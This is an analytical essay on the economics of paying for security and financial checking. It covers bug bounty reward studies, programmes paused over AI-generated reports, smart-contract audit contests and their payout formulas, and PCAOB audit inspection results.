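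A few people earn far more. TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026) describes a researcher who claims to have made half a million dollars from Google with the help of an AI system. That is over a hundred times the two-year average, although the two figures cover different periods.

A full distribution of earnings would be more informative than one success story and a few averages. The available figures fit Wang and colleagues' distinction between professional researchers, for whom bounties are an important source of income, and incidental ones, who come across a bug while using a product. Incidental researchers need a reward large enough to make writing a report worthwhile, and paying them more than that should have little effect. Professionals compare rewards and can move to another company's programme.

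### Do higher rewards bring better findings?

Google's increase in rewards in July 2024 gave Wang and colleagues an unusually good chance to test this. The company had barely changed the rewards in its main programme since 2013. It then raised the top ones by about 200% and left those for the least important targets roughly unchanged. Few competitors changed their rewards in the following six months, and AI tools for finding bugs were not yet common.

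The study compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. It also follows two Google programmes whose price lists did not change, one for open-source software. It measures researchers' response as an elasticity, the percentage change in bugs found divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means that raising the average reward by 10% brings 10% more bugs.

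| Type of bug | Found per month | Average reward | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, then 48.3 | $1,507, then $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9, then 15.3 | $2,292, then $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5, then 4.7 | $5,064, then $13,017 | 1.34 |

The response was strongest for bugs in Google's most important services (Tier 0). Researchers found about three more of these per month, and the estimated elasticity was 7.24. The study's figures imply roughly six such bugs in the 18 months before the increase and twenty in the six months after it. With so few cases, the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 32.4), but even the lower end is ten times the elasticity for all bugs together.

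To avoid mistaking an existing trend for an effect of higher pay, Wang and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after July 2024 and measured the jump between them. For Tier 0 the jump was 2.3 bugs per month, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.028). For all bugs it was about ten per month, but the margin of error ran from a fall of eight to a rise of 28. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that higher pay brought more of the most valuable findings, but weak evidence that it brought more findings overall. When Wang and colleagues left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which made up about 40% of the total before the cloud programme split off, the overall increase disappeared but the increase in the most valuable findings remained.

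Multiplying the number of bugs by the average reward gives a monthly bill of about $53,000 before the change and $202,000 after it. Google was paying about $148,000 more per month for 13 more bugs, or about $11,500 for each additional one. The cost per additional bug was high because Google also paid more for bugs that researchers would have reported anyway. Whether that was a good price depends mostly on the three extra Tier 0 bugs, since a single flaw in a Tier 0 service could affect users all over the world.

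After the increase, about as many newcomers sent a first report each month as before, but a small group of them was much more productive than earlier newcomers had been. Researchers who already knew the programme also shifted their attention to more valuable targets. Bugs in ordinary services fell from roughly 29% of the total to 14%. That drop may itself be a benefit, because Google's engineers have to triage those bugs too.

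The study has several weaknesses. In the two comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though the price lists stayed the same, so the average can change a lot for other reasons. Bugs can take months to find, so six months may be too short to see the whole response. The number of Tier 0 bugs gradually fell in later 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the ones that were easier to find. Nobody knows how many of the bugs Google's own engineers would have found without the bounty.

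A more important gap for the question of scarce checking is that Wang and colleagues count only the bugs Google had already confirmed and stripped of duplicates, not the hours its engineers spent rejecting the other reports. The steady number of newcomers suggests that the reward increase caused no flood of reports in 2024, but a convincing false report still took some effort to write then. A company that tripled its rewards now might get the same valuable findings along with thousands of worthless reports. It would then also need something like GitHub's limits on newcomers.

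### Open-source programmes that stopped paying

The Internet Bug Bounty, the shared fund that had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. Leading software companies had funded it since 2012. It had awarded over $1.5 million, 80% of it to people who found flaws and 20% to repairing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to repair them had "substantively shifted".

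Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* notes that the announcement did not make clear whether worthless reports or too many good ones had caused the pause. HackerOne mentioned repair capacity, which fits the second explanation better because false reports need no repair. The timing also fits, since maintainers of curl and the Linux kernel noticed in early 2026 that reports of real bugs had replaced most of the worthless ones.

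The cuts seem to have affected people who had already submitted reports too. *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* (Lyons, 2026) describes a researcher who had reported a medium-severity flaw months earlier and was paid at a new, lower rate. The reward for a medium flaw fell from $1,843 to $297, a cut of 84%, and the reward for a critical flaw fell from $9,250 to $2,257. Lyons reports at least one such case, which does not show how many people lost money this way.

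GitHub did the opposite and applied its old prices to every report filed before its change. When OpenAI raised its rewards, it also topped up those from the previous 30 days. How a programme treats its backlog matters because researchers do their work before they know whether they will be paid. If rewards can fall during the months a report waits to be checked, researchers bear a financial risk, and careful ones with other options will probably be the first to leave.

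Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, lost the money for its bug bounties when the fund paused. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project had taken part since 2016 and, because volunteers run it, has no bounty budget of its own. The volunteers still accept and triage reports without pay, and have promised the same response times.

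Google closed part of its open-source programme for a different reason. On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in software such as the Go programming language. It blamed a large rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, which covers how the software is built and distributed. It has promised news in the first quarter of 2027 but has not said that it will accept product vulnerability reports again then.

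Google had already stopped accepting AI-generated reports in this programme in March, so a ban on AI was evidently not enough to keep automated submissions away. The closure is more surprising given that by October curl had been free of invented reports for months, while Google was still receiving large numbers of invalid ones. One difference is that curl had stopped paying for reports, while Google still offered up to $31,337. This weakly supports the view that money attracts bad reports even when good tools are available. The support is weak because the two organisations may mean different things by "invalid", and because Google's name alone might attract people who run a scanner and submit whatever it produces.

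Intel removed the cash rewards from its bug bounty programme in September, as Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Intel ends paid bug bounties*, so volunteer projects are not the only ones that have stopped paying. Still, most of the remaining money is at companies that can choose their researchers, set their own prices and assign staff to fix the bugs.

### Finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them

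Confirming a flaw protects nobody until somebody repairs it and users install the repair, and repairs can lag far behind reports. Researchers at Microsoft used an AI system to search the Linux kernel and sent its maintainers 59 bug reports. By 11 November, these had led to 38 accepted fixes and 33 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026). About two-thirds of the reports had therefore produced a fix, even though the project has many professional maintainers and a team of researchers was behind each report.

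The other count is far worse, with only about 4% of flaws recorded as fixed. It comes from the security firm VulnCheck, which reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, Infosecurity Magazine wrote in November 2026. Some of the 4,866 may be too recent to have been fixed, and maintainers may have fixed others without the ledger showing it. Many may also be minor, like most of what Anthropic's scanner found in curl, but somebody has to examine each one to find that out.

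Anthropic found these flaws without a bounty, by running its models. If discovery is now this cheap, a fund that spends 80% of its money on it seems to spend far too little on repairs. The Internet Bug Bounty's 20% for repairs came to roughly $300,000 over about 14 years, or about $21,000 a year for all the projects it covered, which would not pay for one full-time engineer.

Suppose a project can repair ten flaws a month and receives twenty valid reports. Doubling the reward might bring in thirty reports, but the project would still repair ten, so its backlog would grow by twenty a month instead of ten. Spending the same money on a maintainer's time would reduce the backlog directly. For volunteer projects, then, the shortage seems to be in triage and repair, and a bounty that pays only for discovery can make it worse.

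Finding more flaws can still be valuable, for two reasons. A project that can repair only ten flaws gains if the extra reports help it pick the ten most dangerous, provided it has time to rank them. A bounty also pays a researcher to tell the owner about a flaw instead of selling it. Wang and colleagues note that brokers who buy ways of attacking software often offer far more than companies do, though only for a narrow range of flaws. A high bounty for those flaws may be worth paying even when the repair team is already busy.

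Sprague replies on behalf of the platforms that AI makes human judgement more valuable. More models don't necessarily bring more perspectives, because companies train them on similar data. Models are also less reliable at finding flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. Researchers can also help decide which findings deserve attention. This is a reasonable case for continuing to pay skilled people, and the Google study supports it for the most valuable bugs. But it doesn't address the problem of repair, because each reported flaw still adds to the maintainers' work, even when a researcher explains why it is serious.

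When HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, it said it was looking for incentives that would turn discoveries into lasting repairs, though it had already described the fund's purpose as both discovery and repair. Google's Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects, is an existing model. Google directed researchers to that program when it stopped taking their vulnerability reports, as Markovic (2026) notes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Paying for a finished patch covers more of the work than paying for a report, but a maintainer still has to check the patch and may have to rewrite it, as curl's maintainers often did with patches from Anthropic's scanner.

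## Smart-contract audits: fixed fees, prize pools and payment per flaw

A flaw that reviewers miss in a smart contract often comes to light through a theft, whereas one in curl or Chrome can stay hidden for years. Smart contracts run decentralised finance (DeFi), in which people lend, borrow and trade digital assets without a bank. The contracts behind each service, together called a protocol, hold its users' deposits. An attacker who finds a flaw may be able to take them, and because the blockchain is public, anyone can see how much was taken. Victims rarely recover the money, since nobody can reverse a transfer.

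Smart-contract audits are voluntary and many of the reports are public, so researchers can compare protocols that bought an audit with protocols that did not. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers 23,818 published findings from 22 audit firms and 218 attacks between January 2022 and March 2026. The attacks cost about $7.76 billion, an average of roughly $36 million each. Auditors rated 15–17% of their findings critical or high in every complete year, so the share of serious flaws has changed little since 2022.

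A theft doesn't always mean that an auditor missed something. In a sample of 135 hacks described in Bonuccelli's *Beyond the Audit*, operational failures accounted for two-thirds of the stolen money. One such failure is a stolen password, which no review of the code would prevent. Bonuccelli writes for Dedaub, a company that sells help with operational security, but the distinction between operational failures and flaws in the code is real. The word "audit" is also used loosely, so two audited protocols may have bought very different amounts of checking. *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?*, by Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson, compared 160 reports from 26 firms and found that they differed widely in scope, in severity labels and in how they handled checking repairs.

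### Three ways to buy a review

In a *fixed-fee audit*, a firm quotes a price based on the length and complexity of the code. The website TechBullion, whose figures are only a rough guide, lists a price of around $50,000 in 2026 for a small protocol with a few hundred lines. At 500 lines, that would be $100 a line.

*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) describes what the firm does for its fee. Auditors read the code for flaws and check that it does what the developers intended. They run tools that examine the code without executing it, then execute it in a controlled environment to see how it behaves. They also look for ways someone could profit from the rules themselves, such as a lending protocol's collateral requirements. The developers make repairs and the auditors test again, sometimes several times, before the final report. The audit takes weeks or months.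 Some firms now also use AI agents. At Trail of Bits, agents spent six months building analysis tools for one audit, according to *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026).

An *audit contest* is usually open to anyone for a few weeks. The protocol's developers, called the sponsor, fund the prize pool. After the deadline, a judge sorts the findings, and the platform pays those who found valid flaws. The best-known platform was Code4rena, which calls its entrants wardens.

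A *continuing bounty* works much like the company programmes at Google or Microsoft. It has no deadline, so it also covers code that developers change after an audit. But someone who finds a serious flaw in a smart contract can use it to steal the deposits, so the reward has to compete with theft as well as with other bounties.

Projects mostly use these products in sequence. Landsman and colleagues found that audit firms did over 91% of the reviews before launch, while bounty hunters did 77% of the reviews after launch.

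### How a contest divides its prize pool

Code4rena's *Awarding* gives the formula for turning findings into shares of the pool. If *n* entrants report the same flaw, each of them receives:

- for a high-severity flaw, 10 × 0.85^(*n*−1) / *n* shares
- for a medium-severity flaw, 3 × 0.85^(*n*−1) / *n* shares

If the judge picks an entrant's report for the final document, the entrant gets 30% more shares for that report. Each share is worth the pool divided by the total number of shares.

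Suppose a pool of $100,000 and a codebase in which entrants find three flaws:

| Flaw | Finders | Shares | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 1 | 13.00 | $54,400 |
| B, high | 3 | 3.13 for the chosen report, 2.41 for each of the others | $13,100 and $10,100 each |
| C, medium | 2 | 1.66 for the chosen report, 1.28 for the other | $6,900 and $5,300 |

There are 23.88 shares in all, worth about $4,188 each. (The example leaves out two bonuses of 10% of the pool each, one for finding the most flaws that few others found and one for finding the most valid flaws.)

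The sole finder of flaw A earns more than everyone else together. In Code4rena's own, more extreme example, the only person to find one high-severity flaw gets about $4,800 of a $5,000 pool, while 19 people who found another share about $200. Entrants therefore have good reason to look where others don't, which is probably the best argument for contests. If AI tools lead many entrants to the same flaws, they will earn almost nothing for finding them.

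The sponsor knows the total cost in advance but not the price per flaw. If the code had contained only flaw C, its two finders would have split the entire $100,000. Well-written code therefore costs the most per flaw found. Entrants also can't tell beforehand how many flaws the code contains.

The factor of 0.85 is meant to stop people from reporting one flaw under several names. A sole finder who uses two names drops from 10 shares to 8.5, before the bonus for the chosen report. Electisec asks whether the formula deters this in every case, and arithmetic shows that it doesn't. If one other person has found the same high-severity flaw, a single report earns 4.25 shares, but two reports under different names earn 4.82 between them. With three other finders, a second name raises the total from 1.54 shares to 2.09, a gain of 36%. Because the formula doesn't deter duplicate reports of common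 findings, a platform also needs some way of checking who its entrants are.

Other platforms use variations on this formula. Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* gives the same 10 points for a high-severity flaw and 3 for a medium one but reduces them less for duplicates, so two finders of a high-severity flaw get 4.5 points each. Cyfrin's *How Payouts Work* values a high-severity flaw at five times a medium one, rather than about three times. HackenProof divides the pool by severity before the contest begins and reserves 40% of it for critical flaws.

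### The judge's work

To apply the formula, someone must decide what counts as a flaw, how severe it is and which reports describe the same flaw. Under Code4rena's rules, reports are duplicates if they share a root cause. A report that identifies the flaw but misses its worst consequence may get 25%, 50% or 75% of the normal credit. The judge can also reject all of an entrant's submissions to a contest if the entrant keeps sending in poor work.

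Zellic, an audit firm that bought Code4rena in 2024, describes the judges as independent auditors who must often sort hundreds or even thousands of reports. It calls the job "tedious (and thankless)" and says clients don't want to do it themselves. According to Code4rena's documentation, the judge gets a share of the prize pool, while Zellic describes a separate judging fee. Either way, the sponsor pays for triage, whereas curl's bounty never paid anyone to do it.

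A judge's share of the prize pool doesn't grow with the number of reports. If a judge receives $5,000 for a contest that attracts 500 reports, the judge earns $10 per report. If AI tools help entrants send 2,000, that falls to $2.50, and the judge has to work four times as long or read less carefully. A sponsor could pay the judge per report instead, but then wouldn't know the total cost in advance.

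### Trivial findings and thin coverage

Contests had a problem with low-value submissions well before AI tools were good at finding flaws. In August 2023, Cyfrin's platform stopped accepting purely informational findings and suggestions for making code cheaper to run. Code4rena had each entrant put minor points into a single report. According to Zellic, 4% of the prize pool was set aside for these reports, and only the best three earned anything. API Evangelist's *Code4rena* counts 26,898 findings, 1,607 of them high-severity, from more than 512 audits over five years. That is about 53 findings per audit, three of them high-severity.

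Coverage is harder to judge. A firm that accepts a fixed fee promises to review the agreed code, whereas no contest entrant is responsible for reading all of it. Entrants can join several contests at once, look for the kinds of flaw they know best, and leave when a prize looks unlikely. The platform can't tell the sponsor how much attention each part of the code received, or whether anyone read it at all.

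The advertised number of participants can also be a poor guide to how much review the code received. Zellic describes a rival's $1.2 million contest that advertised 573 participants, of whom only 58 submitted a valid finding. Zellic had a reason to choose an unflattering example, but some platforms do count everyone who clicks a button to join. If all 573 had worked seriously, they would have earned an average of about $2,100 each for a contest that may last weeks.

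Prizes are also very unequal, which averages don't show. In 2024 the blockchain project zkSync put $1.1 million into a Code4rena contest, and one entrant, known as xuwinnie, won over $500,000 of it, according to Runtime Verification, another audit firm. An occasional prize of this size may draw excellent people to a big contest. Other entrants may earn more by skimming several contests than by studying one codebase thoroughly. This is an inference from the incentives, since none of these figures measures how entrants spend their time.

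### Are audited protocols safer?

Landsman and colleagues provide the most thorough test of whether buying a review prevents thefts. They collected nearly 10,000 audit reports from more than 100 audit firms and bounty programmes, and linked them to 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. They also compiled records of over 300 security breaches, with an average loss of more than $20 million. About 46% of the protocols had an audit before launch, and 4% were hacked within six months of launch.

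The odds of a hack were about 36% higher for audited protocols than for unaudited ones, even after the study allowed for features such as size, type of service and launch date. The likely reason is that developers who expect trouble are more likely to hire an auditor. Protocols that operate on several blockchains, or that use an oracle to feed outside data such as market prices into a contract, are both easier to attack and more likely to have an audit. Landsman and colleagues compare audits with police stations, which are more common in areas with more crime but don't cause it.

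The study deals with the problem in two ways. One is to match each audited protocol with an unaudited one that has similar recorded features. In the matched sample, an audit makes no significant difference to the risk of a hack or to the losses.

The other approach is to look for an outside event that led some protocols to buy audits but had no other effect on their security. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi protocol had had an audit. Afterwards, audits became about 11 percentage points more common among protocols whose token holders vote on decisions, compared with the rest. The estimate based on this change also shows no significant effect, but its margin of error is so wide that it fits almost any effect.

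The matched comparison is more informative. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 18% lower odds of a hack to 62% higher odds, so the average audit is unlikely to have a large benefit, but even a small one could justify the cost. Hacks cost an average of $1.07 million per protocol, including protocols that lost nothing. Reducing that by 18% would save about $190,000, several times the $50,000 that a small audit might cost.

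But a few very large protocols account for much of that average. The median protocol held about $320,000 on the day after its launch, so a $50,000 audit would cost 16% of the money it protects. These figures also make audits look weaker because they include thefts that no code review could prevent. If half of all hacks come from operational failures, audits that prevent half of the others lower the total by only a quarter.

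### Top-tier firms and bounties

Landsman and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, associating lower breach risk with top-tier audit firms and with what they call decentralized auditors. They use that term for bounty hunters who examine protocols already in operation, not for people who enter contests before launch, so the result is not evidence for or against contests.

The study counts a firm as "top-tier" if it was among the three largest by number of protocols audited in the previous six months. It lists CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken, and later Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist, but not Trail of Bits or OpenZeppelin, which both appear in Sherlock's *Top 10 Best Smart Contract Auditing Companies in 2026* (2026). The category therefore measures how busy a firm is, and some highly regarded specialists probably ended up in the bottom tier.

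The evidence for top-tier firms depends on the method. In a simple comparison, their clients suffered more hacks than protocols without an audit. Among audited protocols alone, after adjusting for which ones chose to have an audit, the difference is not statistically significant. A benefit appears in an analysis based on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues reason that the new tool let teams with public code on GitHub do more of their own checking. Those teams became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier firm. The estimate implies that they then suffered more hacks, which Landsman and colleagues attribute to the missing audits. They also describe the effect on losses as significant, but the margin of error in their results table is far too wide to support that claim.

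This reading assumes ChatGPT affected hacks only by changing who hired an auditor, which is hard to believe. Attackers could use it to study public code, and developers could use it to write code with new flaws. Both would make top-tier audits look more useful than they are. Teams could also use it to find their own mistakes, which would have the opposite effect.

The results of a further analysis, based on how common community voting was on different blockchains before the protocols launched, also favour top-tier firms. But community voting may affect security directly, and protocols that used it suffered more hacks in several of the study's regressions.

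The study follows protocols month by month and finds fewer hacks after a bounty begins, but timing could explain at least part of the difference. Nearly 80% of hacks happen in the first six months after launch, and many protocols start a bounty only after a hack. Months without a bounty would therefore contain more hacks even if bounties had no effect. The study's listed controls don't include a protocol's age.

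To get around such problems, Landsman and colleagues use the release of ChatGPT again, because protocols with code on GitHub became more likely to adopt bounties after it. The estimate implies that those protocols suffered fewer hacks, whereas the analysis of top-tier firms implied more. The two analyses use different samples, so they could both be right. But if the release changed both audits and bounties, it can't isolate the effect of either. The size of the estimate is another reason for caution, because it implies that starting a bounty lowers the chance of a hack by 28 percentage points, when only 4% of protocols suffer one in the dangerous first six months.

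The finding that an audit as such brings no reliable benefit is fairly solid. The findings about top-tier firms and bounties are plausible associations that a developer might reasonably act on, but they aren't good evidence of causation. Another version of the abstract for *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols*, on Lyandres's website (Lyandres, 2024), is more cautious. It calls the evidence "descriptive" and repeats that audits at launch have no significant link with breaches, but it doesn't claim that top-tier firms or bounties reduce breaches.

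### What a missed flaw costs the auditor

Landsman and colleagues find that when hackers breach a protocol, the firm that audited it loses about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months, or about a fifth of the average share of a top-tier firm. They find no significant loss after six or twelve months. They base this on only six firms, so the exact figure is uncertain, and they could have missed a lasting loss.

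An auditor's market share seems to depend on publicity as well as the quality of its audits. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken had all audited Poly Network before an attacker took $600 million from it in August 2021. CertiK published a technical explanation within 48 hours, and its market share fell from about 35% to 25% and then recovered. PeckShield followed the stolen money on Twitter and regained only part of the share it lost. Hacken mostly spoke to its clients in private, and its share dropped from 15–20% to below 5%. Three cases can't prove that the firms' responses caused these different outcomes, but all three firms had missed the same flaw.

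Clients also react to hacks. Protocols without a top-tier auditor often hire one after being hacked, and the chance of starting a bounty within six months rises by 15–20 percentage points from about 10%. Hacks of other protocols have a similar effect. After six especially large hacks, new protocols with oracles became 5.1 percentage points more likely than others to choose a top-tier firm. Buyers evidently value careful checking more after they have seen a failure, when the first victims have already lost their deposits.

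Little beyond reputation makes a smart-contract auditor careful. Auditors need no licence, follow no universally accepted standard, and face nothing like the well-defined liability rules that apply to auditors of company accounts. The average breach costs as much as 400 audits at $50,000 each, so a firm that had to cover its clients' losses would need expensive insurance or much higher fees. Most of the loss falls on users, who neither chose the auditor nor negotiated the contract. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to buy too little checking under these conditions.

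A contest weakens even the reputational penalty for missing a flaw. An entrant who reads the faulty function and misses the flaw loses only the chance of a prize, and nobody else knows that the entrant looked. The judge assesses only the flaws that entrants report. A theft may hurt the platform's reputation, but the platform employs neither the judge nor the entrants.

### Prices and platforms in late 2026

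Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it would close. Immunefi, a bounty company, agreed to help move Code4rena's bounty customers to its own platform, according to TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision*. AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* reports that Immunefi was also taking on Code4rena's researchers.

The closure doesn't prove that contests are a bad way to find flaws. TodayOnChain reports that it came during a surge in attacks and a sharp fall in deposits at DeFi protocols, which presumably left sponsors with less money for reviews. The platform's finances may also have contributed. The Block's *Zellic acquires Paradigm-backed smart contract audit platform Code4rena* reports that Zellic, when it bought the platform, promised clients its own audits combined with the wider coverage of a contest. But by Zellic's own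 account, the entrants received the whole prize pool and the judge received the judging fee. If Zellic charged little else, the contests depended on Zellic being willing to run them to support its audit business.

Fixed-fee audits still seem to be the standard product, but their prices are hard to compare because firms usually quote for each job and public price guides often come from companies with a commercial interest. Sherlock ranks itself first in its list of the best audit companies, updated on 10 November 2026.

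The list is more useful as evidence of what Sherlock now wants to sell. TechBullion still describes it as a newer firm that introduced competitive reviews, but Sherlock now emphasises audit teams chosen for their past performance, along with automated review and support throughout a protocol's life. Choosing auditors this way resembles GitHub's invitation-only tier, where researchers with a record of valid findings get better-paid work. Contests produced such records as a by-product, because every entrant's results went on a public leaderboard. With fewer contests, newcomers will have fewer chances to show that they are good at finding flaws.

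## Company audits: paid for by the company being checked

Auditors of company accounts have the licences, detailed standards and legal liability that smart-contract auditors lack. In the United States a regulator also re-examines some of their work every year and publishes what it finds. But the company still pays for its own audit, so this market shows how far outside rules can make up for an auditor's interest in keeping the client happy.

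### What an auditor does

A company's managers write its financial statements, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair. No auditor could check every transaction of a large company, so much of the work is testing samples. Suppose an auditor examines 60 of a company's 10,000 invoices, chosen at random. If 5% of the invoices are wrong, the chance that the sample contains no errors is about 5%. If 1% are wrong, that chance is about 55%. Samples of this size catch common errors but often miss rare ones, and a fraud may involve only a few invoices. Auditors therefore also examine the largest and riskiest items individually.

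The auditor's opinion offers "reasonable assurance", a high degree of confidence but not certainty, that the financial statements contain no material misstatement. An error is material if it would probably influence an investor's decision. Auditors often start from a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $5 million for a company that earns $100 million before tax. At many large US companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, the routines meant to keep the figures right, such as having a second person approve each payment.

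The audit firm signs its opinion, and investors who lose money may sue the firm over it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, can also bar the firm from auditing listed companies. The firm's main defence is to show that it followed auditing standards, so it records each test in files called workpapers.

### Why the company pays

US law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, so they need audits whether or not their managers want the figures checked. Investors are the main users of audits, but each benefits no matter who pays and would rather leave the cost to the others. Charging the company solves this problem because its shareholders then share the cost in proportion to what they own.

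Auditors have a conflict of interest because the company that pays them is also the one whose mistakes they are supposed to report. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, restricted the other services an auditor may sell to the same client, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audits. The client still pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, note that three former SEC chairmen had supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. They knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed the incentives of such auditors.

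### Finding a misstatement and reporting it

The economist Linda DeAngelo gave the standard definition of audit quality in her 1981 paper *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*. It is the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both find a misstatement and report it:

audit quality = chance of finding a misstatement × chance of reporting it once found

Audit quality can be measured as the share of misstatements that an auditor both finds and reports. An auditor who finds 80% of misstatements and reports half of those scores 40%, while one who finds 50% and reports 90% of those scores 45%. Finding misstatements depends on skill and effort, and reporting them depends on independence from the client. An auditor who reports a misstatement may lose the client. Bug bounties hardly have this problem, because researchers earn their money by reporting flaws to the company.

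DeAngelo argued that large audit firms are more likely to report what they find. An auditor who already knows a client's books can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so every existing client is worth some future profit. A client can therefore pressure its auditor by threatening to leave. But if the auditor gives in and is found out, other clients may leave, and a large firm has more clients to lose.

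Suppose each client is worth $100,000 in future profit, and an auditor who reports a client's misstatement loses that client. If the auditor hides it, there is a 10% chance that it comes to light and drives away half of the auditor's other clients. An auditor with four other clients has an expected loss of $20,000 from hiding the misstatement, which is less than the $100,000 lost by reporting it. With 100 other clients, the expected loss from hiding it is $500,000, so the auditor is better off reporting it.

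The example assumes that clients are equally valuable and that the firm decides as a whole. In practice, one client may provide most of a partner's income, and that partner has a lot to lose by reporting a problem even if the firm does not. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms in the world when its client Enron failed in 2001. Clients left and the firm collapsed within a year, much as DeAngelo's argument predicts, but the risk of losing them had not prevented the bad audits.

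Large audit firms also tend to have large clients with good accounting departments, which makes the firms' audits look better. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011) compared similar clients of large and small firms and found little difference in their accounts. DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017) tried many ways of matching the clients and found an advantage for large firms in most of them. Some advantage therefore seems likely, but simple comparisons exaggerate it.

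### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors read parts of an auditor's files and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor did not have enough evidence.

In 2025 the inspectors looked at 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the results by type of firm:

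| Type of audit firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US members of global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

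The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives the overall rate for 2023 as 46%, so it has halved in two years. The Big Four's combined rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters. Their 8% in 2025 is a large improvement on 2023 but only a small one on 2020.

The table only partly supports DeAngelo. The Big Four have the lowest deficiency rate, but the two other global network firms in the US did far worse. Flook (2026) reports 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO, slightly above the average for US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients. Members of global networks outside the US had twice the deficiency rate of the American firms whose famous names they share, so a valuable brand evidently doesn't guarantee careful work throughout the organisation.

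A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. In one of the three deficient audits described in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), the firm had not tested any controls over the prices that a consumer goods company used to record some of its revenue, and had used too small a sample to test revenue in one business unit. The prices and revenue may still have been correct. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) points out that only one of 312 reviewed audits led a company to correct its published accounts. The Center represents the audit industry, but the PCAOB also warns against assuming that a deficiency means the accounts were misstated.

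The low number of corrections is less reassuring than it seems. The inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public statements, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong. The deficiency rate mostly measures whether auditors did enough work. It is a poor measure of how many misstatements they missed, and an even worse measure of how many they found and kept quiet about.

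### Why the inspected audits are not a random sample

The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because it thinks they carry a high risk of misstatement. Of the 64 Deloitte audits in the 2025 inspection, it chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team that looks at current problems picked the other four. Within each audit, inspectors concentrate on difficult areas and on those where they have found mistakes before. The published deficiency rates are therefore probably higher than the rate for all audits. But inspectors read only part of each file and may miss deficiencies elsewhere in it.

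Deloitte's figures give a rough idea of how much the selection affects the deficiency rate. In 2023 the inspectors found deficiencies in nine of the 42 audits they had picked for risk and in three of the other 14, or 21% of each group. In 2025 all three deficient audits were among the 48 picked for risk. These samples are too small to measure the effect reliably, but they give no reason to assume that a firm's ordinary audits are nearly free of deficiencies.

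The PCAOB also warns that its results may not be comparable between years or firms, because the mix of audits it inspects changes. At Deloitte, the inspectors chose 48 audits for risk and 12 at random in both 2024 and 2025, so a shift towards random selection can't explain the firm's latest result. But in 2025 more of the audits covered internal controls as well as the accounts (57, up from 50), and the inspectors looked at inventory in 22 audits, up from 12.

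### Better audits or a softer regulator?

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions whether the Big Four could really have improved so much in a year. EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The rate for the Big Four as a whole fell from 20% to 8% in the latest year. If their true rate had stayed the same, a fall that large would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times, according to a calculation that the AI model Claude did and the post's author checked. Continuing the earlier trend would have brought the rate down to between 14% and 17%, which accounts for a quarter to half of the latest fall.

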